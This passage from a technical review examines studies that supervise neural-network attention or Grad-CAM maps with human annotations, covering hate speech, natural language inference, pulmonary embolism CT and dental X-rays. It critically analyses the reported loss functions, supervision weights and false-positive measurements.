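Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, observed this kind of collapse in an image network trained without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. When training updated both sides of the comparison, the loss quickly reached its minimum because the network gave every image the same output. A classifier built on those outputs was 0.1% accurate, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Treating one side as a constant at each update prevented the collapse, and accuracy was 67.7%. The encoders of Gong and colleagues have no such safeguard, but a collapse there would do less damage because the classifier would still learn from the labels and would lose only the supervision of its attention.

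Even when the encoders respond to their inputs, the loss can be lowest for the wrong attention. For a two-word comment, one encoder could compute $\tanh(5(t_2 - t_1))$ and the other $\tanh(5(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2))$. If the annotators marked the second word, the loss would be lowest when all the attention was on the first.

The results suggest that the encoded loss had some effect before any collapse. The model trained with it reached a PR AUC of 0.654, compared with 0.585 for the ordinary attention model in the first row of the table. If the encoded loss had been inactive throughout, both models would have been trained on comment labels alone.

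Gong and colleagues also checked where the attention went by averaging the attention weights within each sentence of an abusive test comment and picking the sentence with the highest average. The model with the encoded loss was more likely than either unsupervised model to pick a sentence that the annotators had labelled abusive. This is evidence that supervision shifted attention towards abusive sentences, but the test is easy. More than half of the abusive comments (56.6%) do not mix abusive and harmless sentences, so almost any pick counts as correct. If every mixed comment had one abusive and one harmless sentence, picking at random would be right about 78% of the time.

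In the comment about fretting, the attention did not simply copy its target. The whole comment is one abusive sentence, so its target would be flat, and a model that matched such targets exactly would have given the insulting phrase no more weight than "fret". With the encoded loss, the model gave the phrase high weights, as a reader would want. Either the encoders allowed the attention to be more selective than its target, or the classification loss made it more selective. Gong and colleagues did not report how much the encoded vectors varied from comment to comment, which would have shown whether the encoders had collapsed.

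### Radiologists' outlines and a recurrent network

*Automatic Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism Using an Attention-guided Framework* (Shi, Rajan and colleagues, 2020) supervised an image network and then trained a recurrent network on its output. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage, usually a blood clot, in an artery of the lung. A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of cross-sections called slices. Radiologists outlined every clot on slices about 10 mm apart in 1,670 scans, producing 10,388 outlined slices. The image network classified whether each slab of five neighbouring slices contained a clot.

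This network has no attention weights. Shi and colleagues instead supervised a gradient-based map called Grad-CAM, which scores each region of an image by how much it raises the output for a class. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $f^k$, each a grid of 24 × 24 numbers. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly the class score $g$ depends on each feature map, then adds the maps up in those proportions:

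$$w_k = \frac{1}{24^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial g}{\partial f^k_{ij}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k f^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The values of $A$ do not sum to one, and the network does not use them to weight anything. Shi and colleagues divided them by their maximum, shrank the radiologists' outlines to the same 24 × 24 grid, and added a loss that penalizes poor overlap between the two. This loss had a supervision weight of 1.

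Supervising this map may constrain a classifier more tightly than supervising an LSTM's attention weights. The image network averages each feature map over the grid, and a single linear layer turns the averages into the class score. The score is therefore a sum of contributions from the 576 grid positions, and $A$ shows the positive ones. Moving the map onto the clot changes which positions raise the score. But in the LSTM, the attention can move while the layer above still gets the same information from a different hidden state. The image network can also have this problem, because the features at each position also respond to the surrounding tissue.

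The second stage is a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that takes grids of features as input. Its input was the image network's last feature maps for 50 slabs per scan, running up and down the chest, and its output was one probability of embolism for the patient. It was trained only on patient-level labels, with no outline or attention loss, while the image network's weights stayed fixed. The study therefore tests whether supervision produces better features for a recurrent network, not the effect of supervising recurrent attention itself.

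Supervision raised the image network's AUC from 0.932 to 0.953 on validation slabs. Shi and colleagues measured patient-level results on a separate test set of 2,160 scans, 517 of them with an embolism.

| Training of the image network | Scans available to train the recurrent network | Patient AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 11,052 | 0.643 |
| Labels and outlines | 2,263 | 0.739 |
| Labels and outlines | 11,052 | 0.812 |

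With the same scans, supervision raised patient AUC from 0.643 to 0.812, eight times the gain on slabs, where AUC rose from 0.932 to 0.953. Part of the difference is because slab AUC had little room to improve. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of wrongly ordered pairs that supervision removed, which was 47% for patients and 31% for slabs.

Shi and colleagues attribute the rest to spurious cues. Without supervision, the attention maps mostly highlighted regions with no clot. The researchers suggest that background such as ribs or vertebrae may happen to correlate with the label in the training slabs. A network that relies on such a cue will do well on validation slabs from the same collection.

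The choice of slabs could have created a cue of this kind. The positive slabs were centred on outlined clots, while the negative slabs came from random positions in 593 scans without an embolism. Clots lie in arteries, which are larger at some heights in the chest than at others, so a network could have learned to recognise a slab's height from the surrounding bones. That would help it separate the training slabs but not compare patients, because every scan includes every height.

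False positives also accumulate over a scan. If the image network wrongly flagged 1% of clot-free slabs and its errors were independent, 39% of healthy patients would have at least one flagged slab out of 50. At 10%, more than 99% would. Shi and colleagues found that averaging the slab predictions or taking their maximum was only slightly better than guessing. They used a recurrent network because several positive slabs in a row are more likely to indicate a real clot than isolated ones. In an interview with MIDL Vision (2020), a conference magazine, Shi said that the unsupervised network's many false positives caused its poor patient-level results. The image network was frozen, so the recurrent network could not correct features that responded to bone.

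The slab and patient results also come from different data. The researchers used the validation slabs to choose which version of the image network to keep, and they do not state whether slabs from one scan could appear in both training and validation. Both this selection and any such overlap would inflate the slab results. *Pi-PE* (Rajan, Beymer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project by members of the same group, reported a drop from 0.94 on validation data to 0.85 on test data. A drop of that size is therefore normal for this task, but the unsupervised network's drop was three times as large.

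The 0.643 is a weak baseline. Shi and colleagues also trained a three-dimensional network on patient-level labels, without outlines, and it reached 0.787 on the same test set. The supervised system beat that by only 0.025, so most of the gain from supervision came from fixing a two-stage design that worked badly without it. At a threshold of 0.5, the supervised system's accuracy was 78.1%, while a model that labeled every patient healthy would have scored 76.1%.

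### Supervising scores instead of softmax weights

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, wanted attention to match human rationales without losing accuracy. They supervised recurrent attention directly and found that the usual method failed. They posted the study online again in January 2025, but it uses an older kind of encoder, a bidirectional LSTM that reads fixed word vectors.

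Nguyen and colleagues report that supervising the softmax weights "did not work out in practice", but they give no figures. They attribute the failure to the fact that attention weights must sum to one, while human marks are separate yes-or-no judgements. If an annotator marks five words, each is labelled 1, but the attention weights on those words can average at most 0.2.

They therefore supervised the scores $e_i$ that go into the softmax. A sigmoid function turns each score into a number $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, independently of the other words, so all five marked words can have values close to 1 at once. The softmax weights still determine the weighted sum that the model uses to classify.

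Sparse marks also let a model lower a word-by-word loss by giving every word a low value, because most of the terms in the loss are for unmarked words. For example, if an annotator marked 2 of the 20 words in a post, a model that highlights nothing makes two errors. That is the same number as a model that highlights both marked words and two others, even though the second model has found all the evidence.

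The Jaccard loss distinguishes between these cases. Duque-Arias, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, in *On Power Jaccard Losses for Semantic Segmentation*, the source that Nguyen and colleagues cite for it, define the loss as one minus the overlap divided by the union. With $m_i$ as the mark on word $i$, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \beta_i m_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i m_i - \sum_i \beta_i m_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-e_i)} .$$

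If the model highlights nothing, the loss is 1, the worst possible. If it highlights four words, including both marked ones, the overlap is 2 and the union is 4, so the loss is 0.5. Unmarked words that the model leaves out don't enter the formula, so they don't lower the loss in longer texts. Nguyen and colleagues print the formula without the "1 −". Minimising that version would push the attention scores away from the marked words, but in their results attention moved towards those words, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

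One of this method's two drawbacks is that the loss no longer depends only on the attention weights. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first word is marked, the sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the loss is 0.605. Subtracting 1 from every score lowers the loss to 0.587 but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Some of the training can therefore go into changes that don't affect attention.

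The other drawback matters more for false positives. If a text has no marks, the overlap is zero and the loss is 1 for any scores, so the loss gives no training signal for attention in harmless posts. The overlap loss that Shi and colleagues used has the same weakness on scans without a clot, unless the code adds a smoothing constant.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on HateXplain, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, with supervision weights from 0 to 0.1 and three runs per setting. Supervision brought attention closer to the human annotations on all three datasets. Classification was about as good as without supervision on HateXplain and Yelp, but the F-score fell on e-SNLI. They attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, under which annotators could not mark words that appeared in both sentences, even where a model needs those words to compare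 the sentences.

Supervised attention also covered more of the marked words, but it highlighted more unmarked ones too. Nguyen and colleagues call this a higher false-positive rate, referring to words wrongly highlighted within a text. They do not report how many harmless posts the classifier flagged.

They compared human marks with a cheaper target that weights nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the two text-classification datasets, this target weights each of these words by how often annotators had marked it. On Yelp, supervision with this target brought attention closer to the human marks than supervision with the marks themselves did. On HateXplain it had little effect, probably because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

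Supervising softmax weights does not always fail. Mathew and colleagues did so in a recurrent model on HateXplain, and the comparison in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* shows that the weights then matched human marks much better, with the area under the precision–recall curve for marked words rising from 0.643 to 0.841. Two differences may explain why this worked. Mathew and colleagues used a target distribution that summed to one, like the attention weights, and they tried supervision weights of up to 100, while Nguyen and colleagues stopped at 0.1.

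The classifier itself changed much less. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.9% and ROC AUC from 0.795 to 0.805. One measure of bias, an AUC for ranking abusive posts that don't mention a given group above harmless posts that do, fell from 0.662 to 0.636. A lower value means that harmless posts about the group are more likely to outscore abusive ones, which is the kind of false positive that supervision should reduce. The new model in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* computes its attention with a second recurrent layer and reaches 0.724 on this measure, with an accuracy of 65%. There is no unsupervised version of that model to compare it with, so the improvement could come from the extra layer.

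Nguyen and colleagues compared encoders with one, three and five LSTM layers and found that depth affected the match between attention and human marks more than any training method they tried. The deeper encoders classified better, but their attention resembled the human marks less, with or without supervision. Each additional layer mixes more of the text into every hidden state, so the states become more alike and harder for the scoring step to distinguish. The same mixing occurs in transformers, and in preliminary experiments with BERT-type models, Nguyen and colleagues saw little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention. Eilertsen and colleagues, who supervise [CLS] attention, nevertheless present its most heavily weighted words as the rationale for each prediction.

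## Supervising attention in transformers

A single BERT head can learn to attend to the words that people mark. Eilertsen and colleagues compared the [CLS] row of one head with the human marks in HateXplain, and found a correlation of −0.08 without attention supervision and 0.62 with it. But BERT has 144 heads, and the other 143 can still pass on information about any word. So researchers have to choose which weights to supervise, as well as which alignment loss to use and how strongly to apply it.

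### Choosing the token, layer and head

Most researchers supervise the [CLS] row because the classifier uses the final [CLS] vector. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, add that training on a new task should change this row's weights most. *Disagreeing Rationales* also tests the average over all rows, $\bar a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ji}$, which still sums to one. The average worked better on HateXplain, and the [CLS] row on HateBRXplain. A weakness of the average is that it can match the target even if the [CLS] row gives the marked words little weight, as long as other rows give them enough.

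*X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, takes the dot product of each token's vector with the [CLS] vector and turns the results into weights with a softmax. It supervises these weights rather than a row of the attention matrix. This makes the vectors of marked words more similar to the [CLS] vector but doesn't directly constrain any attention head.

The choice of layer determines how much processing follows the supervised weights. In the last layer, the [CLS] row controls what each head adds to the vector that the classifier uses. If an earlier layer is supervised, later layers can still bring in information from unmarked words. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) reports that supervising the last layer worked better than supervising earlier ones. Eilertsen and colleagues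 found almost no difference between the last six layers, with macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) between 0.671 and 0.687.

They also supervised each of the 12 heads in one layer in turn. Macro F1 ranged from 0.665 to 0.685, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across heads. This is less than their main model's standard deviation of 0.010 across random seeds, so these results give no reason to prefer one head over another.

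Another option is to supervise the average of all heads in a layer. This constrains the heads less, since two heads can each focus on a different marked word and their average will still be split equally between the two words. Herrewijnen and colleagues supervise the last layer this way. They also tried averaging only the top three heads and using attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches [CLS]. Neither changed their results significantly.

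### What each loss rewards

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compared several alignment losses, including mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE), Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and order loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues added attention mass. With $a_i$ as the attention weight on word $i$, $t_i$ as its target and $M$ as the set of marked words, the five losses are

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i-t_i|, \qquad \text{KL}=\sum_i t_i\log\frac{t_i}{a_i},$$

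$$\text{Order}=\sum_{i\in M}\left(\min\left(\frac{a_i}{\max_{j\notin M}a_j}-1,\;0\right)\right)^2, \qquad \text{Mass}=\sum_{i\notin M}a_i .$$

Joshi and colleagues also divide the KL sum by $n$. Herrewijnen and colleagues' published formula for attention mass divides by $n$, but the loss values they report are possible only without that division.

Suppose an annotator marked the first two words of a five-word text, so the target is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows how each loss scores three imperfect attention patterns.

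| Attention weights | MSE | MAE | KL | Order | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.196 | 1.63 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.23, 0.23, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.160 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

MSE penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. MAE measures the total misplaced weight, however it is spread. KL rises steeply when any marked word gets almost no attention, so it gives the first pattern by far the worst score. Attention mass gives that pattern the best score because it measures only the weight on unmarked words, regardless of how the rest is divided among the marked words.

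Order loss requires only that no unmarked word receive more attention than a marked one. The second pattern fully satisfies this, although 54% of its attention is on unmarked words. This tolerance helps when the marks are unreliable, but it makes order loss less useful for reducing false positives, because a group name can keep nearly as much weight as the insult beside it. Neither order loss nor attention mass gives any training signal on a harmless post with no marks, because order loss then has no terms to sum and attention mass is always 1.

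Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a BERT-type model for long texts, on short film-review excerpts (the SST dataset) and supervised its last-layer attention. None of the attention losses significantly improved accuracy on SST. They then tested the models on other kinds of review, with three seeds per setting.

| Test reviews | No supervision | Lowest of six losses | Highest of six losses |
|---|---|---|---|
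| Amazon products | 90.7% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Yelp restaurants | 92.1% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Full-length film reviews | 89.8% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

All six losses did better than no supervision, and the differences between them were small. The largest gain, on full-length film reviews, is the least certain, because the unsupervised model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across its three seeds. Joshi and colleagues favour MAE for sentiment, arguing that it is strict enough to guide the model but still lets words differ in importance. But with attention supervision, MAE was best on only two of the three sets, and by at most a quarter of a point.

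### Why λ needs retuning

According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Joshi's group set λ to 1 for every loss. This gives the losses unequal strength, because their raw sizes differ greatly. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured these sizes on a BERT model before training.

| Loss | Film reviews (489 tokens, 33 marked) | SST (22 tokens, 10 marked) | HateXplain (27 tokens, 11 marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
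| Attention mass | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| KL | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| Order | 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.0002 |
| MAE | 0.00072 | 0.00075 | 0.0026 |
| MSE | 0.0000008 | 0.00002 | 0.0007 |

At λ = 1 on the film reviews, the attention mass loss would be larger than the classification loss of a two-class model that gives both classes equal probability, which is 0.69. The MSE loss would be about a millionth of that classification loss.

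Text length explains much of this. Attention weights and targets both sum to one, so in a text of $n$ tokens a typical weight is about $1/n$, and so is a typical error. MAE averages these errors, so it is also about $1/n$, while MSE averages their squares and is about $1/n^2$. If a text is ten times as long, MAE is therefore roughly ten times smaller and MSE a hundred times smaller. KL and attention mass don't shrink this way, because they sum over the tokens instead of averaging.

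The shape of the target also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply a softmax to the zeros and ones without sharpening. In an average film review, this leaves 84% of the target weight on unmarked words, so a model that spreads its attention evenly already starts close to the target.

These sizes raise a doubt about the results of Joshi and colleagues. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Joshi's group also used softmax targets. If so, MSE at λ = 1 would have added only about 0.00002 to the training objective on SST, yet the model trained with it scored six points above the baseline on full-length film reviews. A term that small could hardly have caused the gain, and unlucky baseline seeds would explain it better. But Joshi and colleagues describe their human rationales as vectors of zeros and ones, and using those directly would make the loss thousands of times larger.

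To put the losses on a common scale, Herrewijnen and colleagues multiply the alignment loss by the ratio of the initial classification loss to the initial alignment loss. On the film reviews, this ratio was 0.42 for attention mass and about 54 million for MSE. They still had to tune λ. For MSE, the best value they found fell from 61 with 100 training reviews to 0.1 with 1,472. Some of that change is probably noise, since they tried only 20 settings each time and chose between them on 182 reviews. No loss was best on all their datasets, and order loss prevented DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model, from learning some tasks.

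### Explanations for natural language inference

The study by Stacey and colleagues remains one of the most thorough tests of attention supervision in transformers, with 25 random seeds for each main BERT result. Its task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain labels, so models often learn to rely on these spurious cues and guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

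The targets came from e-SNLI, where crowd workers highlighted words and also wrote an explanation for each label. Stacey and colleagues turned each explanation into a second set of marks by marking the words it shared with the premise and hypothesis, except common function words. For example, if the premise is that a wet brown dog swims towards the camera, the hypothesis is that a dog is sleeping in his bed, and the explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, the marked words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They divided each set of marks by the number of marked words, then averaged the two sets. This worked slightly better than using either set alone.

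They supervised the [CLS] row in BERT's last layer with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{(h)}-t_i\right)^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the number of supervised heads. The squared errors are summed over the words rather than averaged, so the loss does not shrink as fast with text length. They tried values of λ from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa.

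To choose the heads, they supervised each of the 12 in turn and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. They then supervised the top 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising the top three worked best. Their explanation is that heads have different functions, and forcing all of them to attend to the same words interferes with those functions.

They also tested a design closer to the recurrent models. It adds an attention layer on top of BERT that computes one weight per token, and the classifier uses the weighted sum. The table gives accuracy for models trained on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI annotates.

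| Test set | BERT | Supervised extra layer | Three supervised heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.09% | 90.17% |
| SNLI-hard: pairs that a model misjudged from the hypothesis alone | 79.36% | 79.96% | 80.15% |
| MNLI matched: other genres | 72.28% | 73.10% | 73.19% |
| MNLI mismatched: other genres | 72.52% | 73.03% | 73.36% |
| HANS: pairs that defeat simple syntactic rules | 56.83% | 57.85% | 58.42% |
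| ANLI: pairs written to fool models | 31.81% | 31.47% | 31.41% |

Supervising three heads improved accuracy on the first five sets. The gain on HANS was no longer significant after a correction for testing seven sets (the seventh was the SNLI development set). On ANLI, all the models did about as well as guessing among three labels.

The improvements are reliable but small for a training set of 550,152 annotated pairs. With DeBERTa, supervision raised SNLI accuracy only from 92.59% to 92.69%. Stacey and colleagues also adapted a method that supervises the average of all the heads with a KL divergence loss. It scored 89.99% on SNLI and almost exactly the same as their own method on MNLI, so choosing particular heads helped mainly on data like the training set.

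Supervision removed about 4% of BERT's errors on both SNLI and SNLI-hard, so in proportion it helped no more where the hypothesis cue misleads than it did overall. The gain in percentage points was twice as large on SNLI-hard because BERT makes twice as many errors there. The larger gain is therefore not good evidence that supervision works by weakening the cue.

Supervising three heads raised the share of [CLS] attention on nouns from 28% to 44% and lowered the share on punctuation from 14% to 8%. The premise also received more attention. Its share rose from 31% to 55% even in the layer below the supervised one, so supervising the top layer evidently changed the layers beneath it. More attention to the premise can't fully explain the accuracy gains, because a control that shuffled the targets within each sentence kept the premise's share of the target but scored below unsupervised BERT.

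### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues applied attention supervision to hate speech in a method they call Supervised Rational Attention. They supervise one head of BERT, head 7 in layer 8. They count from zero, so this is the eighth head of the ninth layer, and three more layers follow it. The target is the majority mask, and the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2 ,$$

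where $r_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. It has a supervision weight of 10 and applies only to offensive and hateful posts that have a rationale.

Each of the $k$ marked words has a target of 1, but the attention weights sum to 1, so the loss can't reach zero when $k>1$. The best pattern gives each marked word $1/k$, which leaves a loss of

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{(k-1)^2}{kn} .$$

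In a 23-word post with five marked words, this minimum is 0.139, while spreading the attention evenly gives 0.200.

The remaining loss does no harm in training. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$\sum_i (a_i-r_i)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{i\in M} a_i \;+\; k ,$$

and the model can't change $k$. The middle term rewards attention to marked words, and the first term discourages putting all of it on one word. If the target were divided by $k$ so that it summed to one, the best attention pattern would be the same, but the middle term would have a factor of $2/k$ instead of 2. With five marked words, the raw mask therefore pulls attention towards them five times as hard.

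This makes it possible to compare supervision weights across studies. In the 23-word post, moving from even attention to the best pattern lowers the training objective by 0.61 with the settings of Eilertsen and colleagues, and by 0.16 with those that Stacey and colleagues used for BERT. The first reduction is about four times the second, although the supervision weights, 10 and 1, differ tenfold.

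The table compares the method with earlier models on HateXplain. IoU F1 (intersection over union) counts a post as a match if the words chosen by both the model and the annotators make up more than half of the words chosen by either. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve for the words annotators marked, and it needs no cut-off between highlighted and other words.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
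|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| Recurrent model, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT, first trained to predict hidden rationales | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |

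Attention supervision had little measurable effect on how well the model classified posts. Macro F1 was 0.682 with supervision and 0.674 for plain BERT, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied the supervision weight from 0 to 100, macro F1 moved between 0.669 and 0.694 with no steady trend, and a score that reflects false positives on posts about identity groups barely changed.

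The effect on overlap with human marks was much larger. IoU F1 was 0.539, 2.4 times the best earlier score of 0.222. That ratio probably overstates the improvement. Without supervision, Eilertsen and colleagues' own model had an IoU F1 of 0.019 and a token F1 of 0.122, far below the 0.130 and 0.497 listed for plain BERT, so the two sets of scores must come from different heads or different ways of choosing which words to highlight. On AUPRC, the supervised model scored slightly below plain BERT and well below the recurrent model.

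The fairest comparison is within their own experiments, where supervision raised IoU F1 from 0.019 to 0.537. A supervision weight of only 0.05 raised it to 0.397, about 73% of the full increase. Redirecting one attention head out of 144 is evidently easy and may not require the classifier to change much.

One post in their data, which used a reclaimed racial slur in a friendly way, shows how loosely the head and the decision can be connected. The supervised head put 99% of its attention weight on the slur, but the model correctly classified the post as normal. The head had learned from offensive posts to attend to slurs, and it did so here even though the slur was not evidence of hate.

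On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, supervision raised IoU F1 from 0 to about 0.7, again with little change in classification. But explanations from an unsupervised model can also overlap well with human marks. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding words in many combinations, reached 0.660 on an unsupervised version of the same Portuguese BERT model. On another Portuguese model it reached 0.740, compared with 0.716 for supervised attention.

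### Moral rationales

In January 2026, Vargas and colleagues extended the method to a different kind of annotation. They argued that the moral violations expressed in hateful posts vary less between cultures than abusive words do. Two experts annotated the 7,000 Portuguese comments using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral judgements into five domains, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. They marked the shortest passages that expressed each moral judgement, and the first expert's marks became the attention targets.

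Vargas and colleagues supervised the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention with mean squared error and a weight of 0.001, a ten-thousandth of the weight that Eilertsen and colleagues used with a similar loss. They trained the Portuguese model BERTimbau and the multilingual model mBERT on two tasks, detecting hate speech and identifying the moral domain.

| Task and model | Accuracy: labels only | Accuracy: supervised | Macro F1: labels only | Macro F1: supervised | IoU F1: labels only | IoU F1: supervised |
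|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERTimbau | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| Hate speech, mBERT | 0.534 | 0.541 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.819 | 0.837 |
| Moral domain, BERTimbau | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Moral domain, mBERT | 0.270 | 0.211 | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.727 | 0.740 |

With supervision, BERTimbau classified six more of the 700 hate speech test comments correctly. The text of the study gives the accuracy gain as 0.0004, which can't be right, because a single comment changes accuracy by 0.0014. A different random seed could also produce a gain of about this size, since Eilertsen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.007 across seeds with the same model and comments. On the moral task, supervision made mBERT less accurate.

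Vargas and colleagues also compare their IoU F1 of 0.836 with the 0.716 from Supervised Rational Attention and conclude that moral rationales improve the match with human explanations, but the two scores use different human marks. BERTimbau reached 0.761 on the moral marks without attention supervision, so these marks, or the way the study scores them, are easier to match. mBERT, also without attention supervision, reached 0.819, although its hate classifications were barely more accurate than guessing.

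## Measuring the effect on false positives

Supervision can move attention onto the marked evidence without reducing the number of harmless cases the classifier flags. To measure the effect on false positives, researchers have to count the harmless cases that each model flags. Few do this, and many report only summary scores such as AUC, as the embolism and YouTube studies did.

### Comparing models at the same sensitivity

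A classifier can always produce fewer false positives by flagging fewer cases, so a fair comparison starts from the sensitivity the task requires, say 90%. The researcher finds the threshold at which each model reaches 90% on validation data, applies it to the test data, and compares the models' false-positive rates. If a system has to keep its current threshold, the researcher can use that one but must also report both models' sensitivities, because supervision may lower all of a model's scores slightly. At a fixed threshold, that alone would give fewer false positives and more missed cases.

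The next step is to work out precision at the prevalence expected in use. If a share $\pi$ of cases is truly positive, and the model has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Positive cases are often much more common in test sets than in deployment, so precision measured on a test set can be far higher than a deployed system would achieve.

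A model with a higher AUC does not necessarily produce fewer false positives. Suppose model A reaches 80% sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 5%. If straight lines connect this point to the ends of its ROC curve, its AUC is 0.875. Model B reaches 80% sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 10% and 98% sensitivity at a rate of 20%, which gives it an AUC of 0.921 when its points are connected in the same way. Model B ranks cases better overall, but at 80% sensitivity it wrongly flags twice as many harmless cases as model A.

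F1 can mislead in a similar way, because it combines false positives with missed cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the model found 80 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.59. A model that found 95 and wrongly flagged 100 would have a higher F1, 0.64, despite producing more false positives.

The number of negative test cases also limits what a study can show. If a model flags none of 50 harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%.

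### Jaw lesions at screening prevalence

The clearest reported drop in false positives comes from dental X-rays. Gwak, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-guided jaw bone lesion diagnosis in panoramic radiography using minimal labeling effort*, collected 716 images from one hospital. Of these, 273 showed a cyst or tumour, 173 a lingual mandibular bone depression (a harmless hollow that can look like a tumour), and 270 neither. Two radiologists outlined the lesions. Every training image had a class label, but the researchers used the outlines for only some of the lesion images, 16 in the "5%" setting and 259 in the "100%" setting.

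The last two columns of the table apply their averages over five runs to 10,000 screened patients, of whom 1% have a lesion.

| Lesion images with outlines | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.16% | 94.49% | 545 | 14% |
| 5% | 94.69% | 97.42% | 255 | 27% |
| 10% | 96.66% | 98.38% | 160 | 38% |
| 20% | 97.00% | 98.42% | 156 | 38% |
| 50% | 96.41% | 98.26% | 172 | 36% |
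| 100% | 98.80% | 99.38% | 61 | 62% |

For example, without outlines the model would wrongly flag 545 of the 9,900 healthy patients (5.51%) and correctly flag 88 of the 100 patients with a lesion, so fewer than one in seven flagged patients would have a lesion. With all the outlines, about five in eight would.

Sensitivity and specificity rose together, so a stricter threshold cannot explain the drop in false alarms. The size of the change at each step is less certain, because specificity without outlines had a standard deviation of 1.68 points across runs, or 166 false alarms, and there was no steady improvement between 10% and 50%.

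The false-alarm figures depend on the assumption that the reported specificity applies to healthy patients, which may be wrong. Gwak and colleagues calculated specificity separately for each of the three classes, treating the other two as negative, and averaged the results. For the "healthy" class, a false positive is a patient with a lesion whom the model called healthy. The average therefore mixes false alarms with missed lesions and with confusion between the two kinds of lesion.

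Judging by the reported accuracies, which are averages of the same kind, the model misclassified about 16 of 144 test images without outlines, about 7 with 16 outlines and about 2 with all of them. If the 16 mistakes made without outlines were 8 images of cysts or tumours classified as harmless depressions and 8 of depressions classified as cysts or tumours, the model would have flagged no healthy patients. Its averaged specificity would still be about 94.5%, given roughly 50 healthy images, 50 of cysts or tumours and 44 of depressions in the test set.

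Some of the improvement probably came from separating depressions from cysts and tumours. In a plot of the model's internal features, the two groups overlapped when the model had no outlines and formed distinct clusters when it had all of them. Mistaking a harmless depression for a tumour is also a serious false alarm, but the rate of this error is a poor guide to how many healthy people a screening programme would recall.

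As in the embolism study, Gwak and colleagues supervised a Grad-CAM map rather than attention weights. They turned the map into a nearly black-and-white mask and penalised poor overlap with the radiologists' outline. This penalty applied only to images with an outlined lesion, so any effect on predictions for healthy jaws had to carry over from those images.

How the training images were altered mattered about as much as the outlines. A combination of random flips, small brightness and contrast changes, and a distortion that varied the proportions of the two jaws raised accuracy from 94.50% to 99.17%. Adding all the outlines raised it from 92.41% to 99.17%.

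### Heart scans with misleading movement

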